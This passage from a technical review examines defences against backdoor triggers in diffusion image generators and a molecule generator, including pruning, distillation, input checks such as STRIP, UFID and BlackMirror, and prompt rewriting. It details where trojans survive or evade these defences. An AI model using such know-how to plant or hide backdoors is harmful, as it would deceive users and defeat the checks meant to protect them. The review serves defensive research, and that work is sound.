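*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (Wang, Karim and colleagues, 2025) found similar resistance in a model that generates molecules instead of images. The model represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. Noise is added by randomly changing the atom and bond types. The trigger is a small group of atoms, and the target is a chemically impossible molecule. On one dataset, fine-tuning for 100 passes through clean molecules lowered the ASR from 100% to between 98%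 and 99%. On two others, the ASR fell by at most 8 percentage points.

They also fine-tuned the model on molecules that contained the trigger, which a defender could do only with examples of it. This lowered the ASR by at most 13 points, whereas training classifiers on triggered images with correct labels had removed trojans almost completely. The gap is less discouraging than it looks, because the two repairs aren't equivalent. The classifier learned to give the right answer when the trigger was present, but the molecule model learned to connect triggered molecules with ordinary starting noise, which doesn't teach it to make valid molecules from the attacker's starting noise.

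### Pruning the least active units

Wang and colleagues also tried fine-pruning on the molecule model. They ranked the units using five batches of clean samples, pruned, and then fine-tuned for five passes. This procedure is close to the original method for classifiers.

| Units pruned | ASR | Valid molecules without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% | 97% |
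| 30% | 54% | 86% |
| 40% | 47% | 55% |

Pruning 20% of the units cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a third with no visible harm to the model. Pruning more than that quickly made the model worse at ordinary molecules. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning can't single out the trojan, and that the attack remains a threat even with 40% of the units pruned.

The last row doesn't really support the second conclusion. The attack counts as successful whenever a molecule made with the trigger is invalid, but in that row 45% of the molecules made without the trigger were invalid too. Damage to the model could therefore produce an ASR of about 45% even if no trojan were left, which is close to the measured 47%. The row for 30% is more informative. There, 14% of molecules made without the trigger were invalid, compared with 54% of those made with it, so the trojan was clearly still working.

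The SemBD experiments include a pruning test on Stable Diffusion, and the table gives some of the results. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match ordinary prompts (higher is better). An untampered model had an FID of 24.5 and a CLIP score of 26.4.

| Share pruned | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.8 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 98% | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.3 | 23.2 |
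| 40% | 63% | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| 50% | 0% | 47.5 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.5 | 20.6 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.5 | 16.4 |

No amount of pruning removed the trojan and left a good image generator. At 30% pruning, the images were already somewhat worse, and the trojan was almost unaffected. At 50%, the ASR was zero, but the FID had doubled. A model that follows ordinary prompts so badly may also be unable to draw the attacker's image, so the zero ASR is weak evidence that pruning removed the trojan itself.

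We would expect this if the trojan has few units of its own. SemBD alters matrices that process every prompt, so the parts that carry the trojan also process normal prompts. Pruning alone also failed on classifier trojans that Liu and colleagues built to share units with normal processing.

Fine-tuning after pruning might have recovered some of the quality, as it does in classifiers, but this test seems to cover pruning alone. Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. The pictures were better with 70% pruned than with 50%, and a network with 90% of its units removed should hardly be able to produce images. The researchers may have pruned only certain layers. The general pattern is clear enough, but the exact percentages probably wouldn't carry over to another model or another choice of layers.

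### Disturbing the weights to reveal the target

Chou and colleagues tried adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) on BadDiffusion, their attack with a trigger in the starting noise. ANP disturbs a network's weights to expose the trojan and then prunes the units responsible. Chou and colleagues used only the first step, disturbing the weights of a trojaned diffusion model and checking whether it began to produce the attacker's picture.

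The classifier version didn't run properly on a diffusion model. ANP normally changes weights and biases in proportion to their size, so a unit's output becomes

φ((1 + δ) · w · a + (1 + ξ) · b)

where a is the list of activations from the previous layer, and δ and ξ are the disturbances. With this version, the gradients grew out of control. Chou and colleagues replaced it with

φ(δ̄ · w · a + ξ̄ · b)

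and put the limit on δ̄ and ξ̄ themselves. They also had to change the training algorithm, because the original one performed poorly, and they used learning rates of 0.0002 or less instead of 0.2. So even this test, which is among the closest to direct transfer, required some rebuilding.

The next table shows the average squared error between the revealed picture and the true target after each pass of training, for a model with 5% of its training data poisoned. A low error means the method nearly revealed the target.

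| Learning rate | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.114 | 0.135 | 0.151 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.106 |
| 0.00005 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

At a learning rate of 0.0001, the method made progress for three passes before the picture turned black. At 0.0002, it got worse from the start. With 20% or 50% of the data poisoned, both learning rates ended at exactly 0.106, which suggests that the model had collapsed to the same black picture each time. The lowest learning rate avoided the collapse but never got very close to the target.

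With 20% poisoning, even the best setting only reduced the error to 0.031, while the real trigger produced errors below 0.001 for every trigger and target Chou and colleagues chose. A defender would also have trouble reaching the best result, because it depends on stopping after the right pass. Chou and colleagues could see when the error was lowest because they had the target picture, but a defender would have to judge by eye which of several murky pictures looked most like something an attacker might want.

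The paper concludes that ANP is an unstable way to detect trojans in diffusion models. That is fair, but it doesn't show whether ANP could remove a trojan, because the paper never measures the trojan's strength after the suspicious units are pruned.

ANP did even worse on the invisible noise trigger. The researchers gave it the whole clean training set and the largest disturbance Chou and colleagues had allowed, which had usually worked best on BadDiffusion. The error stayed between 0.19 and 0.28 at both learning rates, about what an untampered model would give. The pictures were black or meaningless from the first pass.

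Chou and colleagues found a simpler countermeasure by accident. At each denoising step, the sampler can estimate the finished picture from the current noisy one. They forced every pixel in this estimate into the valid range from −1 to 1:

x̃_0 = clip( (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t , −1, 1 )

The clipping defence solves the noise formula from training for the original picture, then clips the result. It needs no data, retraining or knowledge of the trigger. With 20% of the training data poisoned and a hat as the target, clipping raised the error between the output and the hat from about 0.00001 to 0.109, which means the hat no longer appeared. The FID stayed at 8.9. The proposed explanation is that clipping weakens the trigger's influence early on and lets the normal process take over.

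They also warned that stronger attacks would probably get around clipping, and the invisible trigger did so. With 5% of the data poisoned, clipping changed that trojan's error only from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Clipping also doesn't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion, because its denoiser works on compressed values, which don't have the same natural limits as pixels.

### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

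Diff-Cleanse, the method by Jiang and colleagues, prunes far more selectively. It first reconstructs a noise trigger, as described earlier, and uses it to find the channels that matter for triggered pictures but not for clean ones. It then prunes those channels, which removes whole filters instead of scattered weights.

Deleting a weight means setting it to zero. The resulting change in the loss is roughly the weight multiplied by its gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 changes the loss by about 0.1. Jiang and colleagues add this up over all the weights in a channel:

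I(i, X) = Σ_k | θ_ik · Σ_{t>T} ∂L_t/∂θ_ik |

Here θ_ik is weight k in channel i, L_t is the denoising loss at step t, and X is the set of inputs. The inner sum covers only the steps noisier than a threshold T, because the trojan affects the loss most at those steps. The defender calculates the score once with clean inputs and once with inputs that contain the reconstructed trigger, then removes the channels whose two scores differ most.

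Suppose three channels have these scores:

| Channel | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Diff-Cleanse would remove channel B. A method that uses only clean inputs would remove channel C first, which does no harm but leaves the trojan in place. It would eventually remove B, but only after deleting many channels like C, which in a real network would be at least somewhat useful.

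Jiang and colleagues compared Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning, an existing method that removes the channels that matter least for clean pictures. Both eliminated the trojans, but Diff-Pruning had to remove 7% to 13% of the channels, while Diff-Cleanse removed only 1% to 2%. Removing 2% with Diff-Pruning hardly affected the trojan.

| Trojan and model | Change in ASR (points) | FID increase, Diff-Pruning | FID increase, Diff-Cleanse |
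|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, small photographs | −100 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| BadDiffusion, faces | −100 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, faces, compressed images | −96 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| TrojDiff, faces, faster sampler | −78 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The smaller drop in the last row seems to mean the trojan was initially weaker, since the two methods reduced the ASR by the same amount and Jiang and colleagues describe the removal as complete.

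The Diff-Pruning result is the most encouraging one for direct transfer, because the method uses no information about the trigger. It suggests that pruning can remove at least some noise trojans from small generators. Jiang and colleagues could watch the ASR fall as they pruned, but a defender without the trigger would have to guess when to stop, and stopping at 2% would have accomplished very little.

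After pruning, Diff-Cleanse fine-tunes the model with the loss

‖ε − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖² + ‖ε_θ′(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

where θ is the weights before pruning and θ′ is the weights after it. The first part is the ordinary training loss. The second keeps the pruned model's predictions close to the original model's on clean pictures. The original has a trojan, but it behaves well as long as the trigger is absent, so it is a good teacher for normal behaviour. For the VillanDiffusion model with compressed images, adding the second part reduced the damage to the FID from 5.4 to 3.0 points.

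The defender can use a small number of clean images for this or, if there are none, pictures generated by the trojaned model. Jiang and colleagues report that the generated pictures worked about as well as real ones. An FID increase of 3.5 would be a noticeable loss of quality, though, since models trained on the small photographs in the BadDiffusion experiments mostly had an FID of around 8 to 13. It is also much larger than the increase that the Elijah paper reports for retraining without pruning.

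One clear advantage of Diff-Cleanse over Elijah is that it doesn't need a very good reconstruction of the trigger. In some cases, the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found produced the attacker's picture only some of the time, but pruning with it still brought the real trigger's attack success rate close to zero. The pattern presumably activated the right channels, but not strongly enough to produce the picture reliably.

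Jiang and colleagues remove whole channels because, they say, trojans tend to return after less structured pruning when the defender fine-tunes the model to restore its quality. This is possibly because a channel with only some of its weights removed still carries a weak trojan signal, which further training can strengthen. They class fine-pruning and ANP as less structured, but both methods delete whole units in classifiers, so the trojans' return may have more to do with where the pruning happens. They note that the older methods concentrate on deep layers, where the best amount of pruning varied widely between attacks.

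None of these models took a prompt. The VillanDiffusion model that works on compressed images is the closest to Stable Diffusion because it has the same basic design, and Diff-Cleanse worked on it. But Diff-Cleanse needs a trigger to compare with, and nobody has a good way to reconstruct one made of words. A defender who already knew the trigger word should be able to score the channels using prompts with and without it.

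### Training the model to ignore a known word

*Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presents SKD-CAG, a method that requires the defender to know the trigger phrase but doesn't need the original training data or a clean copy of the model. A trojaned model still draws properly when the trigger is absent, so SKD-CAG can use the model as its own teacher.

Suppose the prompt is "a red barn" and the trigger is an invisible character. The teacher is the trojaned model with the plain prompt, and the student is the same model with the trigger added. Training adjusts the student's denoiser until it responds to both prompts in the same way. The loss has two parts:

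L = (1 − α) · L_pred + α · L_attn

L_pred is the average squared difference between the teacher's and the student's noise predictions. L_attn is the average squared difference between their cross-attention maps, word by word. The constant α balances the two, and 0.5 worked best. L_attn is supposed to focus the repair on the trigger so that the model keeps everything else it learned.

The student has a map for the trigger, but the teacher doesn't. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes for the teacher's missing map: random noise, which spreads the trigger's influence thinly over the picture; a black image, which gives the trigger no influence; and the map of a random word put in the trigger's place.

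The tests all used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two BadT2I trojans. One put a patch in the corner of the picture, and the other turned the picture black and white. People looked at pictures from 100 triggered prompts and counted the ones without the patch or the black-and-white style. The quality score is CLIP-IQA, an automatic rating of how good a picture looks, where higher is better.

| Method | Patch: clean pictures | Patch: quality | Style: clean pictures | Style: quality |
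|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | Not given | 0.650 | Not given | 0.702 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in the captions | 97% | 0.674 | 81% | 0.637 |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 0.584 | 59% | 0.714 |
| Distillation, noise predictions only | 97% | 0.693 | 90% | 0.705 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100% | 0.689 | 85% | 0.714 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.707 | 93% | 0.716 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45% | 0.668 | 76% | 0.712 |

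The headline results are 100% for the patch and 93% for the style, but they come from different versions of the method. A defender would probably choose the black-image version, which achieved 98% for the patch and 93% for the style. Removing either trojan didn't obviously reduce image quality, and CLIP-IQA scores rose slightly. But CLIP-IQA doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, so it could miss some kinds of damage.

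The attention maps probably didn't make much difference. Without them, distillation removed the patch from 97 pictures and the style from 90. The best versions with attention maps did so for three more pictures in each case, which could easily be chance. A method that fails on 3% of prompts would still succeed on all 100 prompts in a test about once in 20 tries.

The missing figures in the first row also matter because not every triggered prompt sets off a trojan. In BadT2I's original tests, the highest ASR for a style was 75.7%. If the trojan here was about as strong, roughly a quarter of the pictures would have been clean without any repair, and concept erasure's 59% would be a modest improvement. Researchers designed concept erasure to remove things like an artist's style or nudity. Here it is used to try to delete the trigger and whatever the model associates with it. It removed the patch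 from only 20 of the 100 pictures, even after 400 passes of training.

Fine-tuning, by far the simplest method in the table, may have the most interesting result. The defender puts the trigger in the captions of ordinary pictures and trains on them as usual. This removed the patch in 97 of 100 cases. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues dismiss the method as impractical because it uses the original clean pictures, which a defender normally doesn't have. But there is no obvious reason why other captioned photographs, which are plentiful, wouldn't work. Fine-tuning did worse on the style trojan, where the quality score also dropped, so distillation still has some advantage. Still, knowing the trigger seems to matter more than the choice of training method. Fine-tuning on clean data failed against SemBD and the invisible noise trigger, and in both cases the training data didn't show the model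 how to respond to the trigger.

### Which trojans this could repair

SKD-CAG changes only the denoiser, so it suits BadT2I but not Rickrolling, whose trojan is in the text encoder. When that trojan replaces the whole prompt with "a photo of a cat", the denoiser receives no information about the barn the user asked for and can't learn to draw it. Training the denoiser to draw something else would also interfere with real requests for cats. A similar repair of the text encoder might work, but the defender would have to know or guess which component to repair.

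The method also assumes that the trigger adds nothing to the prompt's meaning, so that the prompt without it still describes what the user wanted. This is true of an invisible character and roughly true of "beautiful" in "beautiful cat". But SemBD's trigger is the whole scene, so removing it would remove what the user asked for. When one of its four parts (the cat, the chasing, the butterfly or the garden) was left out, the trojan fired only 3% to 18% of the time, but the prompt then described a different picture. A defender who somehow knew the scene could fine-tune on real pictures of cats chasing butterflies. That should work better than training on unrelated pictures, though the SemBD experiments don't include it.

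In practice, the defender usually has to find the trigger first. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues say that their method still works fairly well with only part of the trigger phrase, which would make the search easier. T2IShield is designed both to find the trigger and to remove its effect. It narrows a suspicious prompt down to one word, then edits the model to break the link between that word and the target. The edit is unlikely to help if the search picked the wrong word.

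Lin and colleagues tested T2IShield's repair in their benchmark, and the changes they list imply that accuracy on clean prompts fell to zero for every attack. An edit aimed at a single word shouldn't destroy everything else the model can do, so the table may contain a mistake or use a different baseline than it appears to. Until that is clear, the results aren't good evidence for or against the repair.

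Defenders can't rely on detectors to supply the trigger either. In the SemBD tests, NaviT2I flagged 12.0% of the triggered prompts, hardly more than the 9.8% it flagged with an untampered model. The simpler T2IShield detector flagged 25.8%, compared with 11.4% for the untampered model. If the detector doesn't flag the prompt, the defender has no suspicious words to investigate.

A defender who knows the trigger may not need to repair the model. If they run it as a service, they could delete the trigger word from every prompt. Retraining makes more sense for defenders who want to pass the model on to others, or who know only part of the trigger and hope the repair will cover the rest.

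Defenders would still need to check that the repair lasts, because it often didn't in the classifiers that Min and colleagues retrained. The main tests of Diff-Cleanse and SKD-CAG measure how often the trojan fires after the repair, not how easily someone could bring it back. Testing how easily it returns would be especially relevant for image generators, because so many users later fine-tune them with pictures and captions from the internet.

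## Can triggered prompts be stopped without opening the model?

Pruning, fine-tuning and most detectors for text-to-image models require access to the model's weights or activations. A defender with only black-box access can still check a prompt by looking at the pictures it produces, or alter every prompt in the hope of breaking any trigger it contains, but neither approach removes the trojan from the model.

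### Checking whether a classifier is too certain

Checking inputs from outside the model comes from work on image classifiers. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) exploits the fact that attackers usually want a trigger that works on any picture. If a yellow square makes the classifier label every sign "speed limit", it should still do so when the defender blends the picture with another one. But blending a clean stop sign with another picture should make the classifier's prediction less certain.

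STRIP blends the input with N clean pictures, one at a time, and classifies each result. Its score is

H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_i y_ni · log₂ y_ni

where y_ni is the probability that the classifier gives to label i for blend n. The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of one answer. It is 0 when the classifier is certain and highest when it considers all labels equally likely. STRIP flags an input if its average entropy is too low.

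Suppose there are three labels and two blends:

| Input | Probabilities, first blend | Probabilities, second blend | Entropies | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.49 and 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Stop sign with trigger | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.02 and 0.09 | 0.06 |

The defender sets the cutoff by scoring some clean pictures, assuming the scores follow a bell curve, and choosing a value that only 1% of clean pictures should fall below. For a traffic-sign classifier, clean pictures averaged 0.53 and the cutoff was 0.081.

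Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted labels, but the formula only measures the classifier's confidence in its prediction for each blend. A classifier that confidently predicted "stop" for one blend and "warning sign" for the next would also get a low H.

Each test of STRIP used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures, with 100 blends of each picture. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP caught all the triggered traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, but missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square as the trigger. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs. STRIP also detected a trigger that covered the whole picture, which Neural Cleanse would probably miss because it looks for small triggers.

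STRIP is much less suitable for triggers that work only on some classes. Gao and colleagues planted one that worked on 98.2% of pictures from seven CIFAR-10 classes but on less than 20% of ships and trucks. They concluded that a defender with no examples of triggered pictures probably couldn't detect it. STRIP also flagged none of the triggered pictures from a later attack, in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), though the test had only 20.

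### Comparing pictures instead of labels

An image generator doesn't output label probabilities, so a defender needs another way to detect when changing the input has too little effect on the output. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes the prompt and measures how similar the images remain.

UFID makes four altered prompts by adding a random phrase to the user's prompt each time, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". It generates a picture from each, turns the pictures into vectors with CLIP's image encoder, and calculates

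D = Σ_{m<n} cos(z_m, z_n) / (M · (M − 1))

Here z_m is the vector for picture m, M is the number of pictures, and the sum includes each pair once. D is therefore half the average similarity between two pictures. For example, if the average similarity is 0.9, D is 0.45. UFID flags the prompt if D is above a threshold, which the defender sets using about 20 clean prompts.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, UFID's AUROC was 94% to 96% for VillanDiffusion, about 90% for the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling, 87% for its style version, and 81% to 82% for a personalisation attack. For generators that take no prompt, UFID adds faint noise to the starting noise instead, and the AUROC was at least 96%. Replacing CLIP's image encoder with one trained on ImageNet lowered the AUROC for VillanDiffusion from 94% to 64%.

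UFID works best when the target is a fixed image. A triggered VillanDiffusion prompt produces the same cat whether or not it ends with "Iron Man". But if the trojan only replaces a dog with a cat, adding "Iron Man" should change the picture about as much as it would without the trigger. Guan and colleagues' mathematical argument for UFID assumes that triggered pictures vary less than clean ones. This assumption failed in their test of a BadT2I trojan that turned motorbikes into bikes, where clean and triggered prompts had almost indistinguishable scores.

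To catch such trojans, they added a second CLIP score, which measures how poorly the picture matches the prompt. With both scores, the AUROC for BadT2I was 90% for patches, 94% for objects and 86% for styles. Those results may not hold up well. In *BlackMirror*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP's match score alone, not the two scores together, and its F1 score was only 50% for BadT2I's patches, 56% for its objects and 38% for its styles. One wrong object has little effect on the overall match, since a cat on a sofa still matches most of a prompt for a dog on a sofa.

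Guan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about UFID and makes the trojan's output more varied by mixing clean pictures into the target. This made detection harder, but the trojan soon stopped producing anything like the intended picture. However, the experiment used a fixed-image trojan, and an attacker who only wants to swap an object gets varied pictures without extra effort.

### Looking for content the prompt didn't ask for

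BlackMirror checks the separate things in a picture instead of comparing whole pictures. It uses a language model to read the prompt and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to examine the result:

1. List the objects in the prompt.
2. List the objects in the picture several times, and keep those that appear in at least half of the lists.
3. Note which objects are in the picture but not the prompt, and which are in the prompt but not the picture.
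4. Remove some of the objects that appeared correctly from the prompt, and generate five new pictures.
5. Check whether the same discrepancies appear in the new pictures.

Suppose a triggered prompt asks for a dog on a sofa, and the picture shows a cat on a sofa beside a lamp. BlackMirror removes the sofa from the prompt and generates more pictures. If the cat appears in all of them but the lamp in only two, the cat is evidence of a trojan and the lamp probably isn't.

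For each unexpected object o, the score is

s(o) = (1/N) · Σ_i p_i(o)

where N is the number of new pictures and p_i(o) is the vision-language model's probability that picture i contains the object. For a missing object, BlackMirror uses 1 − p_i(o). It flags the prompt if any score is above 0.999. It also asks whether the picture contains a patch that looks pasted in, and whether it has one of six listed styles.

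Li and colleagues compared BlackMirror with UFID on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table shows the share of triggered prompts each method caught and the share of clean prompts it wrongly flagged.

| Trojan | UFID: caught | UFID: false alarms | BlackMirror: caught | BlackMirror: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 83.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.1% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
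| BadT2I, object | 76.0% | 52.0% | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit, object | 66.7% | 37.9% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| Personalisation, object | 73.9% | 51.9% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| BadT2I, patch | 84.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| Rickrolling, style | 64.5% | 68.4% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| BadT2I, style | 88.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 28.0% |

BlackMirror did better on everything except fixed images, where UFID had no false alarms. Its average F1 score of 89.5% was even slightly higher than the 87.1% for NaviT2I, which reads the model's activations. But the exact percentages are less certain than they look. Li and colleagues describe using 200 prompts per target, half of them clean, but a false-alarm rate of 10.3% would fit 3 false alarms in 29 clean prompts much better than a count out of 100. They also write that false alarms for BadT2I and EvilEdit objects stayed below 5%, which contradicts their table.

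BlackMirror's average false-alarm rate was 15.1%, which is high for a public service. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, the service would block about 150 clean prompts for every triggered one it caught. Without steps 4 and 5, the average rate was 93.1%, because ordinary pictures often contain something the prompt didn't mention.

The list of six styles is another limitation, because a trojan that added a style not on the list could go unnoticed. The list does include black-and-white and pixel art, which were both targets in the Rickrolling tests. Removing objects from the prompt could also remove the trigger by accident. If "latte coffee" triggered a change of style, the picture would still show the coffee, so BlackMirror could delete the phrase.

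### Altering every prompt

A defender can skip detection and change every prompt slightly before the generator receives it. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, combined several such changes. They replaced foreign characters with the Latin letters they resemble, replaced words with synonyms or translations ("white cat" became "white gato"), and added, deleted or swapped random letters.

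| Attack and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, either of two characters | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| Personalisation, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Personalisation, "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |

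The attack success rates fell sharply, but the improvement in FID is suspicious, since misspelling a prompt shouldn't produce better pictures. FID doesn't measure whether each picture matches its prompt. Chew and colleagues used descriptions of faces as prompts, so a picture of the wrong face could still count as a good one.

Later tests found much larger side effects. *Trigger without Trace* (2025), which presents a trojan triggered by sentence structure, reports that the same defence severely reduced how well pictures matched clean prompts and still left the new trojan with an ASR of 35%. Lin and colleagues found that altering prompts raised the FID by 110 points for VillanDiffusion's fixed-image trojan. Small spelling changes can also change the subject of a picture, for example from a cat to a car.

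### Rewriting the prompt to look the same but mean something else

In *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), much the same group argues that synonyms are often too close to the trigger. With an EvilEdit trojan that turned a "beautiful cat" into a zebra, changing the phrase to "pretty neko" still produced a zebra. ("Neko" is Japanese for cat.)

The way EvilEdit changes cross-attention helps to explain this. It replaces a matrix W with W\*, so for a word with text vector c the output changes by (W\* − W) c. In a simple edit aimed at one trigger, this is roughly

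(W\* − W) c ≈ u · (c_triggerᵀ c)

where u is a fixed vector that pushes the output towards the target. The last factor measures how much the word's vector overlaps with the trigger's. If a synonym has 90% of the trigger's overlap with itself, it gets about 90% of the push. The personalisation attack that learns only a new word vector is different, because it leaves the vectors of other words alone. A misspelling or synonym should therefore escape it more easily.

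PEPPER uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite the prompt as a description that is far from the original in meaning but would look similar in a picture. For example, "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage", and a beautiful car might become a metallic chariot on a city street. The rewrite also adds unobtrusive details, which make the prompt longer. If every word received equal attention, lengthening a prompt from 5 to 25 words would reduce a one-word trigger's share from 20% to 4%. This argument is rough, because some trojans work by making the trigger dominate the attention.

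The next table shows the results for some of the triggers, with GPT-4o judging whether the attack succeeded. The short prompts were "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and the long ones were ordinary photo captions that also contained it.

| Attack and trigger | ASR, short: before | ASR, short: after | ASR, long: before | ASR, long: after | FID, long: before | FID, long: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
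| Rickrolling, one character | 99% | 0% | 59% | 0% | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| Personalisation, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 42% | 0% | 22.7 | 32.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% | 27.2 | 35.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 53% | 0% | 39% | 3% | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100% | 21% | 5% | 5% | 23.7 | 32.1 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 24.0 | 32.5 |

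PEPPER stopped most of the attacks but largely failed on "latte coffee". That trojan may affect such a wide range of drinks that even a distant description of coffee activates it. Combining PEPPER with UFID reduced the trojan's ASR to 0%, which is expected because its target is a fixed image. The long-prompt results for EvilEdit don't show whether PEPPER works, because the attack hardly worked on those prompts even without it.

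On short prompts with the "mb pen" trigger, Chew and colleagues also compared PEPPER with simpler changes:

| Change to the prompt | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.1 |
| Synonym for every word | 100% | 48.6 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 99% | 11.2 |
| The 2024 combination of changes | 32% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 0% | 38.0 |

PEPPER attributes its higher FID to small differences in style, such as lighting and composition, and says that the pictures still show what the user wanted. That may be true of many pictures, but a user who asked for a plain photo of a pen might not want a new scene around it. Rewriting the prompt can also go wrong when the trigger is a meaningless word. GPT-4.1 read "sks" as the name of a rifle and rewrote "a photo of sks" as a description of guns on a workbench.

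PEPPER would probably do worse against SemBD, which is triggered by a scene however the prompt describes it. A rewrite that preserves the picture has to preserve the scene, and therefore the trigger.

### When synonyms made a trojan stronger

Lin and colleagues tested synonym replacement by itself. All four trojans in the table were designed to replace a dog with a cat.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Change in ASR (points) | Rest of prompt kept: before | Rest of prompt kept: after |
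|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, new word vector | 88.7% | 40.0% | −48.7 | 30.3% | 67.5% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% | −16.1 | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 96.8% | 100.0% | +3.2 | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 83.3% | +43.0 | 82.2% | 66.7% |

The triggers probably explain the difference between the first two rows and the last two. The personalisation and EvilEdit triggers, "[V] dog" and "beautiful dog", both include an ordinary word that a synonym can replace. Rickrolling's trigger is an unusual character inside a word, and BadT2I's is an invisible character, so replacing the words around them may leave the trigger intact. Rickrolling probably failed in the 2024 tests by Chew and colleagues because the defence replaced look-alike characters. Deleting invisible characters should stop this version of BadT2I just as easily.

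That explains why BadT2I's ASR didn't fall, but not why it doubled. The synonyms may have made the prompt easier to override. BadT2I has to override the word "dog", which the model has learned to follow closely. If the defence replaces it with a less common word such as "hound", the new word may have less influence on the image, so the trigger may work more often. The trojan should still work with the new word, as it did with "puppy". The drop in how much of the rest of the prompt survived fits this explanation, because less familiar words would make the whole prompt harder to follow.

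Another possibility is that the defence itself introduced cats. GPT-4o checked only whether the picture contained a cat, not what caused it to appear. If the program chose synonyms by word-vector similarity, it could have replaced "dog" with "cat", since the two words appear in similar sentences. But this should also have raised EvilEdit's ASR, which fell instead.

The original 40.3% may also have been unusually low, since results for this attack vary widely. Running the altered prompts through an untampered model would show how many cats came from the synonyms. Replacing every word except "dog" would show whether that word was responsible. Lin and colleagues report neither test.

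Replacing words with synonyms changed accuracy on clean prompts by at most 0.22 points, which is surprisingly little if the defence altered many words. The defence may have changed the prompts only slightly, or Lin and colleagues may have measured accuracy on unaltered prompts.

### Clipping during denoising

A provider can use the clipping defence described earlier against triggers in the starting noise. It limits the running estimate of the finished picture to values from −1 to 1. The sampler divides by √ᾱ_t to get this estimate, and √ᾱ_t is tiny at the noisiest steps. If ᾱ_t is 0.0001, the divisor is 0.01, so an excess of 0.05 in the numerator becomes an excess of 5 in the estimate. Clipping brings the estimate back to at most 1, which may be why it interferes with BadDiffusion's trigger.

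Clipping didn't stop the later invisible trigger. It also requires control over the sampler, so the company that runs a generator can add clipping without reading the weights, but the company's customers can't.

### What each method costs

| Method | Extra work for each input | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 10 to 100 classifications | A label or a refusal |
| UFID | 4 pictures and a comparison of every pair | A picture or a refusal |
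| BlackMirror | 5 pictures, plus checks on about 3 suspicious items | A picture or a refusal |
| Synonyms and spelling changes | Changes to the text | A picture from an altered prompt |
| PEPPER | One request to a language model | A picture from a rewritten prompt |
| Clipping | One simple operation at each denoising step | A picture from the original prompt |

STRIP's extra work takes little time because classifying a picture is fast. Making and classifying ten blends took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original input. UFID and BlackMirror need several times as much computation as generating a single picture. Generating the extra pictures in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. NaviT2I runs only about seven denoising steps, which take much less computation than generating one finished picture, but it needs white-box access.

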